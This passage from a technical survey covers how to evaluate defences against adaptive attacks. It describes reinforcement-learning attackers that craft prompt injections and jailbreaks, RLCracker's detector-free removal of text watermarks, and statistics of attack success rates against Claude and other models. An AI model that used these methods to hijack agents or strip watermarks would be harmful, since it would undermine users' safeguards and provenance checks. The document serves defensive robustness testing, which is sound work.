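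Yin and colleagues also ran three search methods against MetaSecAlign, and these succeeded in 11% to 21% of cases. Those low rates may not hold for search in general, since the genetic search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo. Human attackers need no more access than an ordinary user, but what one person learns cannot be transferred automatically to another.

### Collapse and reward exploitation

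Learned attackers often collapse onto one kind of attack. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a policy has found prompts with a high reward, it has little incentive to explore elsewhere. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in prompt injection, where an attacker can keep reusing one successful way of rephrasing its instruction. The objective J does not reward variety, so a policy may maximise it by repeating one reliable attack.

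Relying on one kind of attack may not distort the measured success rate. A student needs only one kind of paraphrase if it works on all her essays. But if it works on only a third of them and the policy has stopped looking for other kinds, the tester will underestimate the defence's vulnerability. Extra attempts also help less when they are nearly identical. In the PISmith study, the standard GRPO attacker succeeded in 5% of single attempts, and on 13% of cases when it had ten attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once 40% of the time. Some of this gap may come from differences between cases rather than from similar attempts, with a few easy cases supplying most of the successes.

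Collapse matters more to someone who wants a list of weaknesses or a stock of training examples. The usual solution is to reward variety directly. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained prompt-injection attackers over several steps with such a reward, and their attacks became nearly as varied as those of a model that had only been prompted. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term helped in one set-up, but when the researchers added it to their best configuration, training collapsed and the success rate became extremely low, for reasons they could not explain.

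Training can also fail through reward exploitation, where the policy earns the reward without doing what the tester intended. For example, if success means that a model's response begins with a chosen word, an attack that reduces the whole response to that word earns the same reward as one that takes control while the model continues its task. If a language model judges success, the policy may learn to produce text that the judge wrongly marks as successful. Testing on new cases will not reveal this if the same judge scores both training and test, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

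### A worked evaluation

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) is a compact example of a full evaluation. The study tests two defences that train a model to respond to an attacked prompt as it would to the clean one. Output consistency trains the model to reproduce its answer to the clean prompt, including the reasoning it writes first. Activation consistency trains its internal states to match those for the clean prompt at a few positions just before it begins to respond.

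Shah and colleagues applied each defence to five reasoning models and trained a separate attacker against every defended and undefended version of each model, so an attack on one defence did not have to transfer to another. In the prompt-injection test, the attacker was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote text that came after the user's data. It succeeded if the target's response began with a chosen word. Each attacker trained on 100 cases in groups of 16 attempts, for about 19,200 attempts in all. They then gave it 8 attempts at each of 108 cases it had not seen, and counted a case as broken if any attempt succeeded.

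The training method came mostly from AutoInject, but AutoInject's results were hard to reproduce with its published gibberish attacks. Handwritten injections in plain English worked 82% to 88% of the time, so the attacker was given examples of those as a warm start. The weight of AutoInject's comparison reward was also set to zero. Early in training, that reward had pushed the attacker towards attacks that were different rather than effective, and after about 200 steps real successes were frequent enough without it.

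The table gives the share of held-out cases that the attacker broke, with 95% intervals for the defended models.

| Model | No defence | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 80.6% (72.1–86.9) | 63.0% (53.6–71.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 94.4% (88.4–97.4) | 59.3% (49.8–68.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 57.4% (48.0–66.3) | 37.0% (28.5–46.4) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 41.7% (32.8–51.1) | 49.5% (42.1–59.1) |
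| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 100% (96.6–100) | 100% (96.6–100) |

Activation consistency did clearly better than output consistency on Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and probably on Qwen3-1.7B. On Phi-4-reasoning, output consistency had the lower attack rate, but the defended model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%, so few people would want to use it. Neither defence protected Gemma.

Some of the figures need care. A second table in the paper gives Gemma's rates as 98.1% and 96.3%, and Phi-4-reasoning's rate under output consistency as 42.6%. Two other Phi-4-reasoning figures, 90.9% and 49.5%, cannot be shares of 108 cases (53 cases would be 49.1% and 54 would be 50%), so they may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of cases. The intervals account for the number of test cases but not for the chance that a second training run would have found a better attack.

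On the same benchmark, the fixed attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time with activation consistency and 2.5% with output consistency. Those are rates per attempt, whereas the trained attacker had eight attempts at each case. If those attempts are independent, a 59.3% chance of breaking a case implies a success rate of at least 11% per attempt, so repetition explains only part of the increase from 0.7% to 59.3%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed attacks succeeded less often against output consistency (27.6%) than against activation consistency (39.3%), but the trained attacker succeeded more often against output consistency.

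The attackers did about as well on the held-out cases as on their training cases. With activation consistency, the rates were 37% and 32% for GPT-OSS-20B, and 59% and 65% for Qwen3-8B. The attackers had evidently learned something more general than how to beat 100 particular prompts. However, the chosen word was the same throughout, so the test shows that what they learned works on new documents and requests, but not whether it works for new goals.

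Shah and colleagues ran a similar test with jailbreaks, but sparse reward may have affected the result. They trained each attacker on only 15 harmful requests, because training on 100 had gone worse, and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 85 new ones. Against activation consistency on Qwen3-8B, the attacker succeeded on none of the 85 new requests and none of the 15 training requests. Against the undefended model, it had succeeded on all or nearly all of the 85. Either a strong defence or an attacker that never had a first success to learn from could explain this. The reward was a graded score from 0 to 1, which should have helped the attacker learn from failed attempts, unless the model's refusals all scored about the same.

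### Training without the detector

All these attackers trained on the defence's own responses. In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained an attacker that never queries the detector. Its target is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that an AI provider's model puts into its text. In a common design, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each position, and the model favours the green ones. The detector, which has the key, counts the green words. The attacker can collect watermarked text but has no access to the key, the detector or its threshold.

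With no detector, the success term S is unavailable, and the researchers put a stand-in in its place. For each word, they compare what an ordinary model would write given only the question with what it would write after seeing the watermarked answer. The policy earns more as its choices approach the first and move away from the second. If Q is the policy's distribution over words, P_h stands for human-like text and P_w for watermarked text, the stand-in is

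KL(Q, P_w) − KL(Q, P_h).

The objective also rewards similarity in meaning and penalises drift and clumsy prose. Every word contributes to the reward, so the attacker can start learning before its first success. The stand-in detector may be a poor guide to the real one, which the researchers use only at the end to score the result.

Training also reduces the need to generate many paraphrases and choose among them. When an untrained model with three billion parameters wrote 20 paraphrases of each text, at least one removed a watermark called EWD for 89% of texts, compared with 32% for a single paraphrase. But an attacker without the detector cannot tell which of the 20 to use. After training on 100 samples, the same model removed EWD from 93% of 500-token texts with one paraphrase each.

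The version of *RLCracker* presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference reports, as its main result, a 98.5% success rate on 1,500-token texts with the Unigram watermark, compared with 6.75% for GPT-4o's paraphrases. This is the comparison most favourable to the attack. On five other watermarks at that length, the same trained model succeeded 67% to 78% of the time, and GPT-4o 10% to 62%. In one case, a smaller untrained model that reasoned before paraphrasing outperformed its trained counterpart, 76% to 68%. Still, the attack shows that keeping a detector secret may not protect a watermark. It also worked on text from models it had not trained on. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the watermarking method, and argue that tests without such knowledge find only weak attacks.

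Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its meaning-similarity score is above 0.7, and the same score is part of the training reward. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, tested RLCracker against watermarks that a model adds by following an instruction in its prompt, and added a separate rating of how much of the content survived. Under the loosest requirement on content, RLCracker evaded detection on more than 97% of responses. But its similarity score was about 0.78, compared with 0.96 for a plain paraphrase by a language model, and the content rating fell from about 4.95 to 3.5. The evasion rate dropped steeply when the test required more of the content to survive.

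## Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

Suppose a tester trains an attacker against the essay detector and only 2% of its paraphrases pass. The detector may be hard to fool, or the attacker may be weak because she chose bad training settings, stopped too early or made a programming mistake. The success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so she also needs evidence about the attacker.

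Weak attackers are common enough to worry about. Yin and colleagues raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 5% to 87% by changing how the attacker learned, without changing the defence. Testers can guard against this by training many attackers instead of one, and by running the attacker against a target already known to be vulnerable.

### Tuning the attacker to each defence

Training an attacker requires a configuration, which is a full set of choices for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Finding a good configuration takes many training runs, so tuning the attacker on one defence and reusing the configuration on the next would save computation. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether good configurations carry over between defences.

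The defences here are methods of training simulated robots to run or hop. The robot reads its sensors and chooses a movement, and the attacker may alter each reading by a limited amount. Each result is the robot's return, its total reward in one episode, so a lower return means a stronger attack.

The researchers trained robots with six defences and attacked each with 432 configurations of an attack called PA-AD, covering every combination of a few values for five settings. The attack's policy picks the movement that would hurt the robot most, and a gradient step then finds the change in the readings that provokes it. For each defence, the researchers listed the strongest 5% of configurations (about 22). They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with five in common would score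 5/39, or about 0.13. The similarity was low, so a tester who tuned PA-AD on one defence and reused the best configuration on another could easily overrate the second defence.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. If many configurations do about equally well, which ones reach the top 5% depends on chance, and even two sets of runs against the same defence would give different lists. Low overlap shows that a borrowed configuration is seldom among the best, but not how much weaker it is.

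In the full test, each robot faced 2,328 learned attackers. PA-AD supplied 1,296 of them. Another 600 came from SA-RL, which trains a policy to choose the altered readings directly, and 432 from Robust SARSA, which learns how much reward each movement will bring and steers the robot towards bad ones. The listed settings work out at 776 different configurations, each run three times. According to Andam and colleagues, earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers. (Their abstract puts the increase at 6 to 14 times, which doesn't match these figures.)

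Excluding the compute used to tune the defences, the test took about 8,292 CPU-hours per simulated environment for all six defences together, or five to six days on a machine with 64 processor cores. The robots' networks have only two layers of 64 units, and an equally thorough test of language models would take far more compute. Shah and colleagues used about 19,200 attempts to train each of their prompt-injection attackers. Training 2,328 such attackers would take about 45 million attempts, each requiring a response from the target model.

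Random search can tune an attack with less compute than a grid search, because the tester draws configurations from the same ranges and stops when the compute budget runs out. Andam and colleagues compared it with their grid, using Robust SARSA against a single defence. They ran searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 random configurations. None found a stronger attack than the grid had, but the larger ones came close.

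That result is roughly what one would expect from the sizes of the searches. The grid for this attack had 144 configurations, more than twice as many as the largest random search. The chance that n random draws include at least one from the best 5% of the range is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 30% for 7 draws and 94% for 56. Random search is therefore likely to find a good attacker fairly soon but unlikely to find the best one. Andam and colleagues prefer the grid because it adds no randomness of its own and others can repeat it exactly. They compared the methods on only one attack and one defence, which isn't enough to show which method finds better attackers for the compute it uses.

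### Summarising many attackers

A tester who runs hundreds of attackers against one defence must decide which results to report. The mean and the median can both mislead because they can hide a few severe failures. Andam and colleagues compared five robots under the 432 PA-AD attacks. The robot with the highest mean and median reward earned almost no reward against a few of the attackers, while another robot had a lower average but never failed so badly.

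Two invented robots with five attackers each show how this happens.

| | Returns under five attackers | Mean | Median | Minimum | CVaR at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100, 900, 950, 980, 1,000 | 786 | 950 | 100 | 500 |
| Robot B | 600, 650, 700, 720, 750 | 684 | 700 | 600 | 625 |

The minimum is the return under the strongest attacker. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages a chosen share of the worst results. At 40%, it averages the worst two of the five, so robot A scores (100 + 900)/2 = 500. Robot A has the better mean and median, but an attacker who can choose among the five methods will use the one that cuts the robot's return to 100. When the results are attack success rates, as for the essay detector, the worst case is the highest rate and CVaR averages the highest few.

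The minimum fits the definition of vulnerability as the best that any permitted attacker can do, but it depends on a single training run. Adding attackers can lower it but never raise it, so a defence will tend to look better after 30 attackers than after 2,328. CVaR is steadier because it averages several runs, but it depends on which configurations the tester included. If she doubled the grid by adding configurations that never work, the minimum would stay the same, but the CVaR at 5% would improve even though the robot had not changed.

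Which defence wins can also depend on the share of attackers that CVaR averages over. In Andam and colleagues' tests on a simulated two-legged walker, their own method, Advis, did better than its rival SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and worse when it covered more. A tester should therefore choose the share before seeing the results. The researchers suggest a small share where rare failures are unacceptable.

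"Worst case" here means the most damaging attacker, not the worst episode. The researchers ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the average of the middle half of the results. This leaves out the worst quarter, so a robot that fell in a fifth of its episodes could still look steady.

### Trying the attacker where it should succeed

The simplest check on an attacker is to train and test it again with the defence switched off. Carlini and colleagues included this in their 2019 checklist for tests of image classifiers, but warned that a bad evaluation can pass every item and a good one can miss some. An attacker that fails against the undefended system can't show that the defence works. If it succeeds, that rules out the crudest faults, such as a judge that never records a success, but the attacker may still be unable to cope with what the defence adds. The jailbreak attackers trained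 by Shah and colleagues passed this check by beating the undefended Qwen3-8B on nearly every request. Their complete failure against the defended model could still mean either that the defence was strong or that the attackers were too weak to test it.

Another check is to lift the limits on the attacker while leaving the defence unchanged. If the essay attacker no longer has to preserve the meaning, it can submit any paragraph that the detector takes for human writing, and it should soon fool the detector almost every time. If it doesn't, something is stopping it from learning. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran the equivalent check on image classifiers by letting the attacker change the pixels as much as it liked. Success is then always possible, because the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. They tried two automated attacks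 on six recently published defences, and for every defence, both attacks failed on at least two of the ten images checked. These attacks were therefore poor evidence that the defences were robust, though the defences may still be as robust as their designers claimed. An attacker that passes this check may still search badly when the limits are restored.

A planted weakness gives a more demanding check, since it leaves most of the defence in place. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built one for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, it works as follows:

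1. The tester makes slightly altered copies of the image, some well within the permitted amount of change and some exactly at the limit.
2. She keeps the defended classifier except for its last layer, and trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an input that the attacker may use and that changes the classifier's answer.
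4. She runs the original attack on this altered classifier and records whether it finds such an input.
5. She gives random guessing about the same number of tries, to see how hard the test is.

The researchers applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences and set the pass mark at 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. One attack found a planted weakness in only 4% of images, because the code let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. With that fixed and more steps allowed, the attack passed the test, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

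Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a planted input that the detector doesn't flag. In the second, it must find a planted input that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck, but it should fail the other. For one published detector, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% on the test and cut accuracy under attack from the reported 99% to below 12%.

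Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one case, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack tried to change whatever label the classifier had given, which sometimes corrected the classifier's mistake. The test couldn't detect this flaw because its altered classifiers make no mistakes on the original images. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still did serious damage to the real defences, though the failures suggest that even stronger attacks exist.

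A tester could adapt the idea to a learned attacker. She might alter a copy of the essay detector so that it passes any essay with a certain harmless feature, one that the untrained attacker produces in about 1 in 1,000 paraphrases. If the attacker doesn't learn to produce that feature in training, a 2% success rate against the real detector is weak evidence that the detector has no weaknesses that rare. If it does, her method can exploit at least some weaknesses that rare, but a real weakness may be harder to learn than a planted one of the same rarity, for instance if it depends on several features together.

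### Budgets and learning curves

An attacker with more freedom should do more damage. When Andam and colleagues doubled the permitted change in the walker's sensor readings, the return of their own method under the Robust SARSA attack fell from 3,190 to 910. But for a defence called Radial on the simulated cheetah, tripling the permitted change lowered the return only from 4,035 to 4,028, compared with 4,054 without an attack. Either Radial is very robust there or the attacker had stopped being effective. Raising the limit until the robot fails, or until even an unlimited attacker can't make it fail, would help show which.

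Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate does not rise, since a rise means that the attack had not finished. One image defence appeared to keep 48% accuracy against a ten-step attack, but Pintor and colleagues reduced this to zero with 100 steps. If the success rate levels off, that shows only that this particular attack has got as far as it can. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the standard gradient attack tended to level off at a poor result whichever fixed step size they tried.

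The tester can judge much of this from a learned attacker's learning curve, which plots reward against training. If the reward only records success or failure, a curve that stays at zero means the attacker had no successes to learn from. If the curve is still climbing at the end, more training would probably have raised the attacker's success rate. A curve that rises and then levels off rules out both problems, but the attacker may still have collapsed onto one kind of attack.

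Pintor and colleagues automated such checks for gradient attacks with six warning signs. One marks an attack as unfinished if its last ten steps still brought at least 1% of its total progress. Another detects "silent success", where the program finds a working attack but carries on and returns a later attempt that fails. They found this fault in the standard gradient attack of all four most widely used attack libraries. Similarly, if a learned attacker's training collapses late, a tester who keeps only the final version can lose a better earlier one. Saving earlier versions avoids this, provided the tester chooses among them using cases outside the final test.

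The researchers found none of the six signs when they tested a classifier trained on adversarial examples, and the classifier kept 48% accuracy. They caution that the absence of these signs doesn't prove robustness, just as a program that passes its tests may still have bugs.

### Attacks of different kinds

A single kind of attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with how secure the defence is. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so a defence's designers can't tune them badly. Two of the attacks follow gradients and adjust their step size automatically, each with a different objective. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth tries random changes and needs only the classifier's output scores. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

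Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. On one model, one of the two gradient attacks left 89% accuracy and the other left zero.

The robot study also shows why testers need several types of learned attacker. PA-AD accounted for more than half of the 2,328 attackers but was the strongest type in only one of the 18 combinations of defence and environment. SA-RL was strongest in seven and Robust SARSA in ten. Against the PA-ATLA defence on the walker, the best SA-RL attacker cut the return from 5,781 to 4,701, while the best Robust SARSA attacker cut it to 1,624. A tester who used only SA-RL could have trained hundreds of attackers and still badly overrated that defence.

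Running a variety of attacks doesn't replace adapting an attack to the defence, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a "minimal test". Against a defence that makes gradients very noisy, AutoAttack left accuracy at 18.5%. Pintor and colleagues averaged out the noise and reduced accuracy to 9% on the 100 images they tested.

Croce and Hein picked AutoAttack's set of attacks by hand, but the later *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles the set automatically. Adaptive AutoAttack searches over settings and objectives for each defence, and Pintor and colleagues report that it does somewhat better than AutoAttack but needs much more computation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, now flags a result as doubtful if the random-change attack beats the three that use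 gradients. The gradient attacks have more information and should not do worse, so this pattern suggests they have failed.

Researchers have also begun to rank the attacks themselves. *AttackBench* (2024) compares 102 gradient attacks on image classifiers under the same query budget. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the combined best results of all the attacks, with 100% meaning it matches them. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that one of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of objective. A tester using the second version could conclude that a defence is strong when the attack was poorly implemented. The ranking can't reveal a weakness common to all 102 attacks, because it scores them only against each other.

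### What a stated budget establishes

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who takes as long as necessary to develop the best possible attack, so no test with a finite budget can fully meet their standard.

But a stated budget does support a narrower claim. Suppose the tester draws 56 configurations at random from a published range, trains one attacker with each, and finds that none gets more than 10% of essays past the detector. If 5.2% of the configurations in that range could do better, the chance of missing them all would be 0.948⁵⁶, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the range yields an attacker that exceeds the 10% rate. If she drew 300 configurations and none exceeded it, the limit would be about 1%. This is an advantage of random search over a grid, which doesn't support the calculation because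 its configurations are not a random sample.

The claim is weaker against someone with a larger budget. If 5.2% of configurations exceed a 10% success rate, a person who trains 50 attackers with configurations drawn from the same range has a 93% chance of finding at least one. The claim also doesn't cover kinds of attack outside that range. Reporting the best success rate after 5, 15 and 50 attackers would at least show whether it was still rising when testing stopped.

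If someone later breaks the detector with 10,000 training runs, the earlier result still holds for attackers who can do only a few. The failure of 56 attackers gives the university some reassurance about a student who trains one at home, but very little about a humanizer company.

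## What counts as a successful attack

To report an attack success rate (ASR), a tester has to decide what counts as a success, which cases the attacker must work on, how many attempts it gets at each, and who or what judges the result. Testers who choose differently can report very different rates for the same attack on the same detector.

Suppose an attacker rewrites five AI-written essays in four styles each. The tester runs the detector on all 20 paraphrases. A program then compares each paraphrase's meaning with the original's, and a person reads both texts.

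| Essay | Style A | Style B | Style C | Style D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Sound | Factual error | Sound |
| 2 | Flagged | Factual error | Flagged | Sound |
| 3 | Garbled | Flagged | Flagged | Factual error |
| 4 | Flagged | Flagged | Garbled | Flagged |
| 5 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

The detector missed every paraphrase except those marked "flagged". The program rejected the garbled paraphrases but accepted those with a factual error, which the reader rejected. Depending on how they are counted, these outcomes can give any of the following rates.

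| What the tester counts | Condition for success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Every paraphrase | Passes the detector | 9 of 20, or 45% |
| Every paraphrase | Passes, and the program accepts the meaning | 7 of 20, or 35% |
| Every paraphrase | Passes, and the reader accepts the meaning | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Essays, using the best single style (D) | Passes the detector | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Essays, using any of the four styles | Passes the detector | 4 of 5, or 80% |
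| Essays 1 to 3 only, using any style | Passes the detector | 3 of 3, or 100% |

The 60% rate is also likely to fall on new essays, because the tester chose style D after seeing which style did best on these five. Published names for these rates can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some jailbreak studies use "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single attack, while others use it for the rate of success with any of several attacks.

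### The condition and the cases

In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants scored points only if they got the AI agent to carry out the injected task and still finish the user's own. For the main results, Nasr and colleagues used an easier condition, which they also used for their automated attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the injected task, whether or not it also finished the user's.

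An average success rate can combine harmless successes with serious ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an average success rate of 57% over five injected tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and then demand a ransom. The rates for individual tasks ranged well above and below the average. In a third task, the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which matters far more than sending the email.

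Some cases may not belong in the set. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, in which models had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. One category was meant to contain political requests that break OpenAI's usage policy, but they judged that only one of its ten requests clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

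The test cases can also change with the attack. He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections against several defences on a small language model. The average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save computation, the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, part of the increase comes from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

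### Repeated attempts

If pᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on case i, and attempts are independent, the share of cases that fall within k attempts is

ASR(k) = the average over all cases of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Suppose 2% of single attempts succeed. If every case has the same 2% chance, 100 attempts will succeed at least once in 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ of cases, or about 87%. But if attempts always succeed on 2% of cases and never on the rest, the rate after 100 attempts is still 2%. One attempt per case isn't enough to distinguish these situations.

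A limit on resubmissions protects the university well in the first situation but does nothing in the second, where the university would do better to find out what the weak cases have in common.

For a given single-attempt success rate, independent attempts produce the highest many-attempt rate when every case has the same chance of success. The rate is lower if the chances differ between cases, while an attacker who learns from failures may exceed this maximum. Several recent tests report both rates, so their results can be compared with it. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus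 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two later models. The last column gives the rate that equal, independent chances would produce.

| Target | Attempts | Single-attempt rate | Many-attempt rate | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
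| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 were equally likely to succeed, the success rate after 10 attempts would be fairly close to the measured one, but the rate after 100 would be much higher than measured. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others. Neither the 4.7% rate after one attempt nor the 63% rate after 100 can be calculated from the other, so testers need to measure and report both.

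Testers also mean different things by an attempt. CAISI reran the same attack text, so its attempts differed only through randomness in the model's responses, whereas other attackers write a new text each time. When Nasr and colleagues trained attackers by reinforcement learning, each session had five rounds of revision and was scored by its best round, so one session is closer to five attempts than to one.

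A reported success rate can be a per-attempt rate even when the attacker makes many attempts against each target. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. This is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded. Anthropic made 2,200 to 3,200 attempts in each test, so 1.4% amounts to between 31 and 45 successes. Nearly all of these could have come from one environment, or they could have been spread across every environment.

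The two kinds of rate can differ widely in competitions. Participants in the competition by Nasr and colleagues beat every challenge, yet only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini defended by Prompt Sandwiching. Novices and people who resubmit the same text many times also lower the share of submissions that succeed. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Another competition drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against each of the 13 models.

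### Intervals

If an attacker fails on all of 100 essays drawn at random, its true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of 100 failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. The tester can therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. With n independent cases and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were an independent random sample of the situations that matter, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. This bound would apply only to the attacker used in the test, because the calculation accounts only for sampling error in the choice of scenarios.

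Repeated attempts at one case are not independent cases. In the earlier example, the attack always succeeds on 2% of essays and never on the rest. A tester who picks 10 essays and makes 100 attempts at each has an 82% chance of seeing all 1,000 attempts fail. If she treats them as 1,000 independent cases, she will report an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true rate is 2%. Her 10 independent cases only support an upper bound of 26%.

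Usually the attempts at one case are partly alike. With n cases, m attempts at each and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same case, the data are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts for estimating the single-attempt rate. If 25 environments get 100 attempts each and ρ is 0.1, the 2,500 attempts are worth about 229. A simple way to avoid the problem is to work out one result per case and base the interval on the number of cases.

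A success rate can be based on few scenarios, even when each is attacked many times. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the 200-attempt success rate against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. Both percentages could come from as few as 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in 11 without the safeguards and 8 with them. If there were only 14, the 95% intervals would be about 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%, and the benefit of the safeguards would be uncertain despite thousands of attempts.

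Test scenarios that share a user request or an injected task may give similar results. A tester who pairs 20 user requests with 5 injected tasks gets 100 scenarios, but if the outcome depends mostly on the injected task, the effective sample size is closer to 5 than to 100.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can count a failed attack as a success or overlook a real one. Let t be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real successes that it recognises, and f its false positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is α, the expected result for single attempts is

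expected ASR = tα + f(1 − α).

When successes are rare, false positives can outnumber them. If the true success rate α is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes (t) but also counts 2% of failures as successes (f), the expected measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Missed successes matter more when successes are common. With the same judge, a true rate of 90% would be measured as about 81%.

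The more attempts an attacker makes on a case, the more likely the judge is to report at least one false success. Suppose every attempt fails, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting success on each one. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 63%. A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for measuring how many cases are broken at least once over many attempts.

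A judge's errors can also differ between targets, which distorts comparisons even when its overall accuracy is the same for each. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. For the first system, it identifies 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

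In a 2024 experiment by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, recounted by Chouldechova and colleagues, the choice of judge reversed which of two models looked more vulnerable to a jailbreak. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Jailbreak studies still rarely report a judge's error rates separately for each target, so readers usually can't correct for them. A tester who knows the judge's true positive rate t and false positive rate f on a target can calculate the true success rate α from the measured rate ASR, as α = (ASR − f)/(t − f).

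Checking an agent's actions with a program requires less interpretation than judging text, but these programs also make mistakes. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them. In the competition by Nasr and colleagues, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on participants' appeals.

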